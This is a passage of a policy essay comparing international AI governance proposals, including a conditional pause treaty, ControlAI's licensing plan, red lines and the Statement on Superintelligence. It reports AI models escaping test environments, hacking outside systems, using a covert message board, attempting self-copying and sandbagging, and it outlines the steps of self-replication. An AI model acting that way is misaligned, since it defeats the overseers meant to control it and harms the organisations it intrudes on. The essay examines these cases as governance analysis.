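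Barten replies that states should sign early, even if the pause comes later. In TIME he warned that another breakthrough like the transformer, the 2017 design behind modern language models, might make human-level AI possible within a few months of training, leaving governments no time to negotiate a treaty. With a treaty in force, each country would also know that its rivals had agreed to stop under the same conditions. In the Metacast interview, he added that governments that doubt the danger have no reason to refuse, since the treaty would never restrict them if they were right. He said he would find it hard to impose a pause immediately even if he had the power, because AI was probably not yet dangerous enough and the economic reasons to continue were strong.

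This is a good answer to the worry that diplomacy is slow, but a weaker one to the worry that the institutes might call a pause too late. Barten accepted that very fast progress would be dangerous. The institutes could allow for errors by calling a pause well before the point they feared. But a larger margin would give up more of the benefits of AI, and a large enough one would make the treaty much like a compute cap.

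The institutes would also have to recognise when the trigger had occurred. Someone drafting a conditional treaty in 2020 might well have listed a model's attempts to preserve or copy itself as a reason to stop. But when researchers observed such attempts in experiments, they disagreed about what the attempts meant, and development continued.

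## A Narrow Path and its licences for bounded AI, 2024

Andrea Miotti, who had co-written the 2023 compute-cap treaty, published *A Narrow Path* in October 2024 with colleagues at ControlAI, the non-profit he directs. The plan would ban superintelligence and license other powerful AI. Before releasing a system, a developer would have to explain why the system would not do certain dangerous things, whereas Barten's treaty would let a laboratory carry on until an institute found danger.

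### Three phases and a 20-year goal

In Phase 0, called Safety, countries pass laws and set up regulators to stop anyone from building superintelligence. Phase 1, Stability, adds international institutions so that rivalry between states does not undo those laws. These include an inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency and a joint laboratory, the Global Unit for AI Research and Development (GUARD). GUARD could do riskier work than private companies and, after showing that its results were safe, would share them with member countries. In Phase 2, Flourishing, scientists learn to build AI that can automate much human labour but stays under human control.

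Parts of this design appeared in *Taking control* (2023), which proposed a multinational AI consortium, a global compute cap, and a duty to show "affirmative evidence of safety" for large models below the cap. *A Narrow Path* adds bans on particular capabilities, so it does not rely on compute limits alone. *A Narrow Path* would also increase developers' liability for systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence, according to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025).

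Phase 0 aims to prevent superintelligence for at least 20 years. In Future of Life Institute Podcast's *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, an interview from the month of publication, Miotti called the number "a forcing function" because it made the drafters ask whether their measures would hold for 20 years, instead of whether each would help a little. He also thought governments would need about that long to build the institutions and the science. Since he expected superintelligence to be possible in three to 15 years, the ban would have to hold for at least five years after companies became able to break it.

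### The conditions of Phase 0

The plan sets four conditions for safety:

- No AI improves other AI.
- No AI can break out of its environment.
- No AI is unbounded.
- Licences keep the general intelligence of AI systems below a superhuman level.

Miotti treats the first two as necessary for the others, because an AI that could redesign itself or leave the computer it runs on could get around any other limit.

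The first condition needs a careful definition, because programmers have always used software to improve software. The plan introduces the term "found systems" for AI, such as ChatGPT, that developers produce by mathematical optimisation instead of writing it by hand. A found system may not improve another found system, so GPT-4 could not help considerably with building GPT-5. But engineers could use a model to transcribe their meetings, and Nvidia could use AI to design chips. Miotti left the cases in between to the courts.

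One early reader argued that the condition would be either too unpopular to adopt or too weak to be useful. The plan's authors replied that their definition leaves most software untouched. Another reader pointed out that it covers nearly all useful modern AI, which would still make the rule onerous. Miotti noted in 2024 that OpenAI and Anthropic were using their models to speed up their engineers. Both companies rely on this far more now, so the rule would be more onerous today.

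Miotti's example for the second condition was OpenAI's o1. Testers had given it a broken computer security puzzle. The model gained control of the virtual machine hosting the puzzle, started a new environment and solved it there. It did not leave the server, and Miotti accepted that people could dispute whether this counted as breaking out. He wanted outside inspectors to decide such cases and companies to bear the burden of proof. He said a model "shouldn't be around" if its company found this ability in it and could neither remove nor constrain it.

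More serious cases followed. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* reports that OpenAI's agents broke into a non-public Australian Medicare portal and used a German wiki as a covert message board. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during testing, and Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems. Applied strictly, the condition would bar the models responsible unless their developers could show they had fixed the problem.

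### What "bounded" means

Bounded AI is AI whose capabilities a developer can limit and justify in advance. Miotti compares it to a bridge, because engineers can calculate how many cars a bridge will hold before they build it. AI developers, by contrast, may still be discovering what a model can do a year after testing it. He thinks a developer should be able to state, for given conditions, that a system "will be able to do this, but not that".

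Some existing systems pass easily. A developer that trains a neural network only on cancer scans and gives it no means of running code can be confident that the network will not hack other computers. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold is far more powerful but still produces only predictions of protein structures.

Miotti disagreed with the podcast host's suggestion that "unbounded" was another word for general. He thinks developers could in principle bound a general model, although nobody had done it. He would require limits only on dangerous or illegal capabilities, such as helping to make biological weapons. For example, a developer might guarantee that it had not trained the model on any chemical data. *Bounded AI might be viable* explores the similar idea of limiting a system along several dimensions at once, so that it stays useful but lacks the abilities that would make its other abilities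 dangerous. These limits should hold even if the system is scheming against its developers.

A bounded system can still be harmful. Miotti accepts that a more powerful AlphaFold could help someone design a new pathogen, even though its developer could predict quite accurately what it would do. Boundedness mainly protects against surprises and loss of control, so the plan would still need rules against misuse.

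### The three licences

ControlAI later condensed the scheme into a brief for legislators, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*. The proposal would turn the public AI safety institutes into independent national regulators that issue three licences.

| Licence | Who needs it | What the regulator requires |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers of models that take more than 10^25 FLOP to train | Detailed plans for reducing risk that match the commitments made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, including how to shut down a system that poses an unacceptable risk |
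| Compute | Cloud providers and data centres above 10^17 FLOP per second | Tracking of hardware and checks on who the customers are |
| Application | Developers who build on a licensed model | Compliance of any changes with the safety rules, with automatic approval if they do not significantly increase the model's capabilities |

A data centre running just below the threshold for a compute licence would reach the training threshold after

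*10^25 ÷ 10^17 = 10^8 seconds*

or a little over three years, if its chips never stood idle. So one unlicensed data centre could not quickly train a model that needed a licence. Ten of them working together perfectly could do it in four months, although Miotti argues that slow connections between sites make this inefficient. The threshold is also low. About 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips would reach it, so many universities and small cloud companies would need licences too.

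*Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* objects that malicious developers can train models without a licence. ControlAI's answer is the compute licence, since these developers would still have to get computing power from somebody. But better algorithms reduce the computing power they need. If a future method cut that amount to a tenth, a single data centre below the threshold could do in four months what now takes three years.

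An AI Safety Board, advised by a group of scientists, would set the thresholds and could order companies to shut models down. Developers who broke the prohibitions could lose their licences and models and face criminal prosecution. The full plan also lets regulators dissolve a company and auction its assets. In an emergency, the plan relies on the cloud provider or the developer to switch a model off. One reader worried that both would hesitate because of the cost, and suggested letting the regulator switch models off directly and allowing companies to sue over needless shutdowns.

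ControlAI's plan and its brief differ in several ways:

- The plan limits the total computing power of each data centre, so that anyone who broke the rules would need years to train a much larger model. The brief requires a licence but sets no upper limit.
- Under the plan, a model that outperforms human remote workers counts as having crossed the compute threshold. The brief refers only to "general intelligence benchmarks".
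- The plan requires a safety justification before a developer deploys a system. The brief also forbids developing a system that has no safety case, so a company would need an argument about a model that does not yet exist.
- The brief lets the regulator forbid even authorised access to outside networks if it considers the extent of the access unsafe.
- The 20-year goal does not appear in the brief.

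Some supporters of stronger AI safety institutes do not want them to issue licences. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues that Britain's institute should be an independent technical body, not a regulator. Companies that share unreleased models with researchers might share less with an agency that could prosecute them. In the United States, licensing would also have to survive legal challenges. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, conclude that the First Amendment may give some protection to a model's algorithms or outputs but does not rule out regulation.

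### One model's application

Suppose that a company called Northgate wants to train a general assistant, Heron, with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. (The company, the model and the regulator's decisions are invented.) Under the brief, the process might go like this:

1. Northgate applies to the national regulator for a training licence. It submits its plan for reducing risks and its procedure for shutting Heron down.
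2. It rents 10,000 H100 chips, which would need about three months at 40 per cent of full speed. The data centre is about 100 times over the compute threshold, so its owner already has a licence and has to check who Northgate is.
3. Northgate writes a safety case for each capability of concern. For biological weapons, it argues that it has removed virology from the training data. For AI that improves AI, it argues that Heron will have no access to the code of its successors.
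4. The regulator accepts the argument and Northgate trains the model. Testers then find that Heron can read virology papers online and turn them into working instructions.
5. The safety case has failed, so the regulator refuses to let Northgate release Heron. Northgate removes the web access, and further tests support the narrower claim that Heron cannot give such help without it. The regulator approves this version.
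6. A translation company that builds on Heron gets automatic approval. A second company wants to restore the web access, which would bring back the dangerous capability, and the regulator turns it down.

The regulator could have refused Northgate at the third step if it had doubted that removing the data would work. The brief does not specify how sure the regulator must be, how long it has to decide or whether an applicant can appeal. Two regulators could therefore follow the same rules and reach opposite decisions about Heron.

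### Whether anyone can justify the limits in advance

The developer must prove safety through a safety case, but Miotti and the brief differ on what the case has to show. In the interview, Miotti mostly discussed what a system is unable to do, while the brief defines a safety case as a robust argument for "why the AI won't use the capabilities of concern". A model that knows how to make a nerve agent but reliably refuses to explain it could meet the brief's standard and fail the stricter one. This matters because people keep finding ways around refusals, as they did in the open challenge that Finke describes.

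Nobody can yet meet the stricter standard for a general model across every capability of concern. Developers can use scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size, data and compute, to forecast that a larger training run will produce a better model, but Miotti points out that these laws do not predict when a model will program or persuade as well as a person. He also recognises that a model trained without chemical data might infer some chemistry from its other training data, so the developer would have to rule that out too.

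Developers can make narrower promises, for example that a model cannot send email because it has no connection to a mail server. These promises hold only as long as the software around the model works. A regulator who required stronger guarantees would have to refuse nearly every frontier model. Under pressure to approve something, the regulator might accept good test results instead, although the plan was meant to require developers to know a system's limits before testing it.

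### A science of intelligence

Phase 2 is supposed to supply the missing knowledge by developing a "science and metrology of intelligence", metrology being the science of measurement. Miotti compares today to the time before thermometers, when people could feel that one pot of water was hotter than another but had no temperature scale. He wants to start with simple comparisons, such as giving AI systems and remote workers the same tasks, and build up to a theory that predicts what a system will be able to do before anyone builds it.

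Regulators could then set limits as engineers do, by finding the danger point and staying well below it. A rule might have the form

*predicted level + margin of error < danger level ÷ safety factor*

If the danger level were 100 on some future scale, the safety factor 2 and the margin of error 15 (all invented figures), developers could build systems with a predicted level below 35. A better theory would reduce the margin of error and allow more capable systems.

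The danger level would be the hardest number to find. Engineers can load a test beam until it breaks, but nobody could safely keep building AI systems until one escaped control. The number would have to come from theory, and Miotti's comparison with nuclear weapons shows both the value and the limits of theory. Before the first atomic test, physicists could calculate whether the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. But Miotti also mentions later bombs that were far more powerful than their designers expected. In the best-known case, the American Castle Bravo test of 1954, the yield was 15 megatons instead of about six because the designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would contribute almost nothing.

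The podcast's host objected that engineers often build things before anyone has a theory of how they work, as they did with the steam engine. Miotti replied, much as Yudkowsky had argued in 2023, that a disaster affecting all of humanity would allow no second attempt. He thought engineers could begin without waiting for a complete theory, by mathematically proving properties of an AI system's core components under stated assumptions. Engineers already use mathematical proof for some military helicopter and nuclear software.

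Researchers have since worked on the measurements but have not agreed on what to measure. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) offers a framework for comparing AI with the abilities of "a well-educated adult", which is close to what Miotti wanted. In August 2026, *Beyond the Turing Test*, from the Cambridge University research centre CHIA, presented an article in *Science* that argues against judging AI by whether it can match or replace a person. A score against human abilities would also describe only a finished model, but the plan requires a forecast before anyone trains it.

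### When the ban would end

The 20 years are a minimum. The brief prohibits systems that surpass human intelligence in general tasks and sets no end date. When the host suggested the world should wait as long as it takes to understand and align such systems, Miotti agreed, but he did not name a test for whether the problem had been solved or a body that would decide. He describes the goal of Phase 2 as "transformative AI, not super intelligence".

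The plan therefore has an exit condition for each licence but none for the ban on superintelligence. A supporter could reply that it is too early to write one before the science exists. Governments would still want to know whether they were signing up to a delay or a permanent ban.

### The 2025 red-teaming

In June 2025, ControlAI and the research organisation Apart Research ran a short contest inviting people to find weaknesses in the plan. Longterm Wiki's *Red Teaming A Narrow Path* has a summary of one entry, in which Gideon Daniel Giftson T examined all six Phase 0 policies. Giftson found vague definitions, technically weak rules on capabilities, unfairness in the licensing system and no planning for rare, extreme events. Giftson proposed oversight starting with chip manufacture and a moratorium on general AI until the tools for analysing it catch up, but thought even these stricter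 measures would not guarantee 20 years without superintelligence.

A reviewer praised the entry for raising the problem of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on tests. Sandbagging could defeat the comparison with remote workers, because a model that scored just below human performance would avoid the extra scrutiny, and its developer would have little reason to investigate why it fell short.

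The reviewer also agreed with Giftson that states had too few incentives to join. Miotti's main incentive is a share of GUARD's discoveries, but GUARD belongs to Phase 1 and the restrictions begin in Phase 0. Some discoveries would also be too dangerous to release openly, and he suggested GUARD might share those only with member governments. A country that signed would therefore give up something now for benefits it might receive later.

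Another participant found four weak points in how the plan would work in China. First, the plan calls for regulators with "adequate independence from political decision-making", which China's system does not offer. Second, local officials might protect a successful laboratory, much as officials in Hebei and Shandong under-reported factory emissions until Beijing sent its own inspectors. Third, laboratories might train several models below the threshold and merge them into a more capable one, although regulators could respond by counting the models' combined compute. Fourth, China would have less reason to stay in the treaty once it could make enough advanced chips of its own.

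The participant suggested relying on competence and outside verification instead of independence. China's civil nuclear regulators answer to ministries led by the Communist Party, but international inspectors work alongside them, and by most accounts the system functions well. ControlAI's brief nevertheless relies on independent national regulators too. Chips, prestige and a role in GUARD could give China reasons to join from the start. The participant did not conclude that a treaty with China was impossible, and thought the United States and its leading laboratories might be the bigger obstacle at the time. Tolga Bilge and Dave Kasten, two of the plan's authors, commented on a draft of this analysis.

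## The Global Call for AI Red Lines, 2025

Under a licensing scheme like ControlAI's, a developer must justify a powerful system before releasing it. With red lines, governments instead name the uses or behaviours of AI that they will not allow, and everything else stays legal. In September 2025, the Global Call for AI Red Lines urged governments to agree on a set of red lines by the end of 2026. As of early December 2026, no agreement appeared close.

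### The text and its backers

Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced the call on 22 September 2025 at a United Nations (UN) meeting for the organisation's 80th anniversary. The organisers were the French Center for AI Safety, the non-profit The Future Society and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. In their press release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), they cited international agreements on biological weapons and human cloning as precedents.

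The call is a few paragraphs long. It warns of engineered pandemics, mass unemployment, large-scale manipulation and growing difficulty in exerting "meaningful human control". It calls for "clear and verifiable red lines" with "robust enforcement mechanisms", so that every provider of advanced AI is accountable to the same thresholds. The organisers avoided centring the message on extinction because most of the former heads of state would otherwise have refused to sign.

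More than 200 people and 70 organisations had signed by the launch, and by July 2026 the totals had passed 300 and 90. The signatories include Andrew Yao and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University in Beijing, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's security chief Jason Clinton. PauseAI also signed, although it wants to halt frontier training altogether. One reason such different signatories could agree is that the text contains no specific red lines. The campaign's website gives examples, but the organisers do not endorse any of them and want scientists and diplomats to define the red lines.

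In March 2024, a group of Chinese and Western scientists had already called for limits on systems that can copy or improve themselves without human oversight, in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

### Human uses and model behaviours

The website divides its ten examples into lines on uses, which restrict what people do with AI, and lines on behaviours, which restrict what the systems can do. The table shows six of the ten examples and what an enforcer would have to find out for each.

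| Example | What it would prohibit | What an enforcer would have to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear command (use) | Delegating launch authority or critical command decisions to AI | Whether a person really makes the decision |
| Impersonation (use) | Deceiving users into thinking they are dealing with a human | Whether the product tells users that it is AI |
| Mass surveillance (use) | Using AI for social scoring or mass surveillance | What a government or company does with its data |
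| Weapons of mass destruction (behaviour) | Deploying systems that facilitate the development of such weapons | Whether the model gives help that people could not easily get elsewhere |
| Self-replication (behaviour) | Developing or deploying systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation | Whether the model could do this if it tried |
| Termination (behaviour) | Developing systems that people cannot shut down at once after losing control of them | Whether a shutdown would work on a system that resisted it |

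A government can obey the red line on nuclear command without knowing how AI models work, because it only has to organise its command so that people make the decisions, whatever the software could do. The United States and China agreed in 2024 that people should make these decisions.

The rule on nuclear command is much harder for other governments to check, because command systems are secret and an officer who approves whatever the software recommends might satisfy its wording. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that verification and enforcement should make cheating far more difficult, for instance by making a banned training run take more than 100 times as long. That is conceivable for training, but changing the software in a command bunker would be easy to do and hard to detect. Insiders may be the best source of evidence there. *Verifying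 International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that whistleblower programmes can help verify many kinds of rule.

With a line on behaviour, inspectors can at least examine the model, if its developer lets them, but what they find is hard to interpret. Some examples require evidence about both the model and its use. The website lists superhuman persuasion as a use, but the line covers only systems that "demonstrably exceed human expert levels" and that someone uses to manipulate large populations. A regulator would have to measure a system's persuasive ability and also find someone using it for such manipulation.

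### How the burden of proof returns

A pure system of red lines, unlike a conditional halt, lets a model that nobody understands go ahead unless someone shows that it crosses a line. A company with a new translation model, for example, would not have to prove that the model was safe in general. Red lines would also have no exit condition, because the organisers define them as limits on what is too dangerous to permit "under any circumstances".

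This works well when governments can safely wait for a violation. If a company passes off its chatbot as a person, a regulator can fine the company and make it stop. But a model that has copied itself across the internet may be impossible to recall, so a regulator has to act before release, and someone must show in advance that the model cannot or will not copy itself. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), in the international debate on red lines this task largely falls to developers, who would have to show that a model lacks a specified dangerous capability before it reaches the market. The study finds that existing rules in those jurisdictions fit this approach poorly.

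Showing that a model cannot copy itself is a narrower task than showing that it is safe, but it is still difficult. The model would have to obtain its own weights (the numbers that make up the model), get access to another computer, install itself there and keep running. Suppose that it succeeds at each of these four steps 60 per cent of the time (an invented figure). Its chance of completing all four is

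*0.6^4 ≈ 0.13*

If it makes ten independent attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once is

*1 − (1 − 0.13)^10 ≈ 0.75*

A ban on systems "capable of replicating" does not specify a success rate or a number of attempts, so diplomats would have to agree on both. They would also have little warning. If the next version succeeded at each step 90 per cent of the time, its chance of replicating in a single attempt would rise from 13 to 66 per cent.

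Tests can also miss a model's ability to copy itself, and one missed model may be enough to cause the harm. If tests caught 90 per cent of the models that could copy themselves, and developers submitted five such models, the chance that at least one would pass would be about 41 per cent (1 − 0.9^5).

A developer might instead admit that a model could copy itself but argue that it will not. That argument would fail under the example as worded, because the example prohibits the capability. Governments could rewrite the line to prohibit only the act, which would block fewer useful models. Developers would then have to show how a model behaves when it does not detect that it is being tested.

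The example also makes an exception for "explicit human authorization". Read literally, the exception would allow a company to tell its models to build their successors, which *A Narrow Path* would ban. The line on termination may instead prohibit more than its supporters intend. A developer cannot switch off copies of a model that other people have downloaded, so a strict reading would rule out publishing the weights of any capable model.

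The organisers point out that AI companies have begun to put lines on behaviour into practice. They quote OpenAI's policy to "halt further development" of models above a critical level of ability in cyberattacks until the company has specified adequate safeguards. The companies that made commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit likewise promised to identify risks that would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated". A line on behaviour can therefore become a conditional halt for one danger, and somebody still has to judge whether the safeguards are good enough.

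### Whether governments will meet the 2026 deadline

The organisers suggested several steps towards an agreement. The AI summit in India in February 2026 could endorse the first red lines, and a UN dialogue in Geneva that July could list clear and verifiable ones. By the end of the year, either a UN General Assembly resolution would invite negotiations or a group of willing ministers would launch them. The call asks for a finished agreement, but this last step would only have started negotiations.

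UN Secretary-General António Guterres said the Geneva meetings "must now give the world direction", according to the United Nations' *From AI to ‘killer robots’* (2026). But Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes the two leading AI powers as moving further apart.

In September 2026, 128 delegations raised AI in the UN General Assembly's annual debate, compared with five in 2022 (Xinhua, *UN General Assembly concludes general debate*, 2026). The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, promoted red lines with independent verification (Arete News, *U.N. rights chief pushes AI 'red lines' as nations compete*, 2026). A statement by 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing and a possible oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). However, President Trump told the Assembly that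 the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026).

Diplomats discuss autonomous weapons, one of the campaign's examples, in a separate forum, where they also missed a 2026 target. Guterres had wanted negotiations on an agreement to begin that year, and seven countries proposed starting them. Keaten reports in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) that the talks ended on 21 November with a promise to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. The forum decides by consensus, so any one country can block a deal. Activists accused Russia and the United States of preventing stronger language.

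Four days later, a UN committee approved a draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. According to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), the draft concerns the UN's role in discussing civilian AI and development, so it is not the resolution the campaign wanted. Guterres has asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, by late 2027 (Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026)). With less than four weeks of 2026 left, governments have announced neither a resolution on red lines nor a ministerial statement launching treaty talks, so they will almost certainly miss the campaign's deadline.

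### Narrow agreement and the arms-control precedents

Supporters of red lines argue that rival governments can agree on a few disasters to avoid even if they disagree about everything else. A government that doubts AI will ever escape control can still promise not to let it launch nuclear weapons, because the promise requires little sacrifice. The organisers report that participants at all six of their workshops identified the same six areas of concern: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. But the Geneva talks suggest that countries can agree that an area is dangerous and still disagree about what to ban.

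The organisers also cite successful treaties. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an international body oversaw the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 72,000 tonnes. Inspectors can weigh a stockpile, but a dangerous ability in a model may not appear until someone finds the right prompt. The Biological Weapons Convention is a closer parallel, since laboratories can use much of the same equipment for medicine and for weapons. That convention has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a large weapons programme after joining. The 2005 UN declaration on human cloning, which the organisers also cite, is not binding.

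Middle powers could also make a treaty on their own, as they did with the 1997 treaty banning landmines, which several of the largest military powers refused to join. An AI agreement without the United States and China would leave out the countries whose companies build the leading models, but its members could keep models that crossed a red line out of their markets.

A specific prohibition also makes violations easier to identify. Governments could argue indefinitely about whether a system was "unsafe", but they can check whether a product tells users that it is AI. They may not want to be bound by such prohibitions, however. The organisers cite as progress Anthropic's refusal in early 2026 to remove limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons from a contract with the American Department of War, but the dispute also suggests that the department would not accept those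 limits.

### Lines crossed unnoticed and dangers nobody named

A developer may cross a red line on AI behaviour before anyone notices. The self-replication example forbids developing such a system as well as deploying it, but a company may learn what a model can do only after training it. The cyber example includes systems that find and exploit unknown software flaws faster than defenders can reliably fix them, and it would be hard to identify the day a model crossed that line. In November 2026, a Microsoft executive told the UN Security Council that the median time from the discovery of a weakness to a working attack had fallen below 24 hours, EconoTimes reported, though that figure does not show that any particular model has crossed the line.

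The organisers' main reply is that governments should act before AI gains these abilities. They cite forecasts with a median date of 2027 for autonomous replication. They also want national regulators to license advanced systems and require audits, with an international body to verify compliance. These measures could catch a dangerous model before release, but they would bring back the prior approval that red lines seemed to avoid.

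Red lines also ban only the dangers they name, and the existing lists differ. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance* records that participants at the 2025 Athens Roundtable conference named seven areas, including autonomous control of critical infrastructure, which is not among the campaign's six. The organisers want specialists to propose further lines, and they cite the chemical weapons treaty's enforcement body, which has begun listing ways people could misuse AI in that field. But specialists can add a danger to a list only after someone has recognised it.

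Of the website's examples, the red line on termination comes closest to covering unexpected dangers, because it applies to any system that people cannot stop, whatever the system is doing. But a developer would have to show that people could always regain control, which is much of what advocates of a halt want developers to prove. A month after the launch, the Future of Life Institute's statement called for a prohibition on superintelligence, whatever its uses or behaviour.

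## The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, calls in a single sentence for a ban on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before" two conditions hold: scientists broadly agree that developers will do it "safely and controllably", and the project has "strong public buy-in". Read strictly, these are minimum conditions, so governments could keep the prohibition in place after both are met.

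The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), lists the best-known signatories. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell signed, as did five Nobel laureates. So did Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser, the right-wing broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, Prince Harry, and Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, counted more than 50,000 signatures soon after the launch. By late July 2026 there were 71,390, including 5,000 from a copy of the petition run by the campaign group Ekō. That is more than twice as many as the 2023 letter received, but since members of the public can sign, the total is weak evidence of scientific opinion.

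### How it differs from the 2023 letter

| Question | 2023 letter | 2025 statement |
|---|---|---|
| What does the measure restrict? | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Developing superintelligence |
| Who bears the burden of proof? | Laboratories and independent experts, who would write safety protocols | In effect, anyone who wants to build superintelligence |
| What standard applies? | Systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt" | Scientific consensus and public buy-in |
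| Who judges? | Outside experts whom the letter does not name | Scientists and the public, with no body to establish what they think |
| What if the evidence never comes? | Unclear, because the pause would last "at least 6 months" | The prohibition stays |

The 2023 letter would have stopped work that companies were about to do, whereas the 2025 statement concerns a technology that did not exist. People could therefore sign the statement without objecting to any current product. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says he refused to sign the 2023 letter but signed the statement, which he takes to cover only work with a substantial chance of directly producing superintelligence.

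The conditions also changed from a technical question, whether a set of protocols makes a system safe, to what scientists and the public believe. The statement therefore doesn't need to specify a mathematical proof, a risk threshold or a safety case, since scientists can decide for themselves what persuades them. But scientists might agree that a dangerous project is safe, or keep disagreeing about a safe one.

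### What would count as scientific consensus

The statement does not specify which scientists count, how many must agree or how sure they must be. Suppose 700 of 1,000 experts think a plan to build superintelligence will be safe and controllable. Whether that is a consensus depends on how someone measures it.

If a survey of 1,000 experts found 70 per cent approval, governments would need to have agreed beforehand whether that was enough. They would also need to agree on who counts as an expert. If 600 of the 1,000 worked for AI companies and 85 per cent of those approved, 510 of the 700 supporters would be company staff. Only 190 of the 400 outsiders would approve, which is less than half. Excluding company staff would therefore reverse the result, but it would also exclude many of the people who know the systems best.

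Researchers already argue about surveys with much less at stake. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction if AI outperformed people at all tasks. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that some AI researchers objected to how such a survey framed its questions and to its funding links with effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a threat to humanity's existence.

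Another model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose scientists review the published evidence and whose member governments approve a summary line by line. Faced with a 70–30 split, a similar panel on superintelligence would probably describe both views and state its confidence in them, and a single determined government could hold up the wording. The panel could also be slow. The IPCC had long temperature records to study, but it began work in 1988 and first called human influence on warming "unequivocal" in 2021. A panel on superintelligence would start without comparable measurements.

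National academies of science could vote instead. If the experts in every country split 70–30 in favour of the plan and each academy cast one vote for its majority view, the academies would approve it unanimously. The same opinions could thus produce 70 per cent support in a survey, deadlock in an intergovernmental panel and unanimous approval among academies.

All three methods can hide how much danger the dissenters see. Suppose that each of the 700 supporters puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.05 per cent, and each of the 300 dissenters puts it at 20 per cent. The median estimate is 0.05 per cent, but the average is

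*(0.7 × 0.05%) + (0.3 × 20%) ≈ 6%*

or about 120 times as high. Someone whose break-even probability of disaster was 0.1 per cent would go ahead on the median and refuse on the average. Neither figure shows who is right. It would be more useful to know whether the majority can answer the dissenters' specific objections, because one person who has found a real flaw matters more than 700 who have not looked for it.

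To be usable, the condition would have to specify an acceptable level of risk as well as a level of agreement. All 1,000 experts could agree that the plan would probably be safe while each still saw a one-in-ten chance of disaster.

### Who would measure public consent

The statement requires public buy-in but does not specify which public. The poll that accompanied it covered only the United States, which has about 4 per cent of the world's people. In a hypothetical case, 30 per cent of people approve in a country of 300 million and 70 per cent approve in a country of 1.4 billion. Across both countries, 63 per cent approve, but most people in the smaller country do not. Requiring every country to agree would let any one of them block the technology. If only the countries with leading AI companies had to agree, most of the people exposed to the risk would have no say.

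The method of gauging public support matters as much as the territory it covers. A poll is cheap and quick, but respondents may not have thought about the subject before and do not have to live with the result as voters do. A referendum would allow time for public debate, though many countries rarely or never hold referendums. Governments could decide on their citizens' behalf, as PauseAI proposes, but some are not accountable to voters.

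A company could also try to win the public support required by the second condition through advertising, without making AI any safer. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the statement, recalled hearing colleagues there say that they needed to "sell the public on AGI" (artificial general intelligence) so that people would not stop them from building it. Requiring scientific consensus as well limits this risk, because public support alone would not lift the ban.

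### The poll released with the statement

The institute published its poll, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), alongside the statement. Bryson Gillette, a communications firm, questioned 2,000 American adults by text message and through an online panel between 29 September and 5 October. The margin of error was 2.2 percentage points. Before answering, respondents read a description of "superhuman AI" as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". It also mentioned enormous benefits, extreme risks, and many researchers' view that such systems might follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks.

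The headline result was that 64 per cent did not want superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or did not want it at all, while 5 per cent supported the status quo. The 64 per cent includes 30 per cent who thought nobody should ever develop it, so only about 34 per cent chose a conditional halt like the one in the statement. The 5 per cent wanted development "as quickly as possible". About 11 per cent more would have left it to normal business processes, which is arguably closer to the status quo, and Bryson Gillette counts both groups as "bought in". Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said in the press release that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", but that figure includes the people content with normal business processes and those who had no clear view.

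If scientists did reach a consensus and everyone stuck to their answer, the 34 per cent who were waiting for proof would join the 16 per cent who were already in favour. Half the public would then be in favour and 30 per cent still opposed, with the rest undecided. That is probably not "strong" buy-in, so the public could keep the ban in place even after the scientists were satisfied.

Lack of knowledge does not seem to explain the opposition. Among people who did best on questions about what AI can already do, 72 per cent were not in favour, compared with 49 per cent of those who did worst. When asked who should decide whether and how to develop such systems, respondents most often chose international scientific organisations and national regulators, and AI companies came fourth. Many people would apparently let the experts decide, whose agreement the statement also requires.

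### What later polls add

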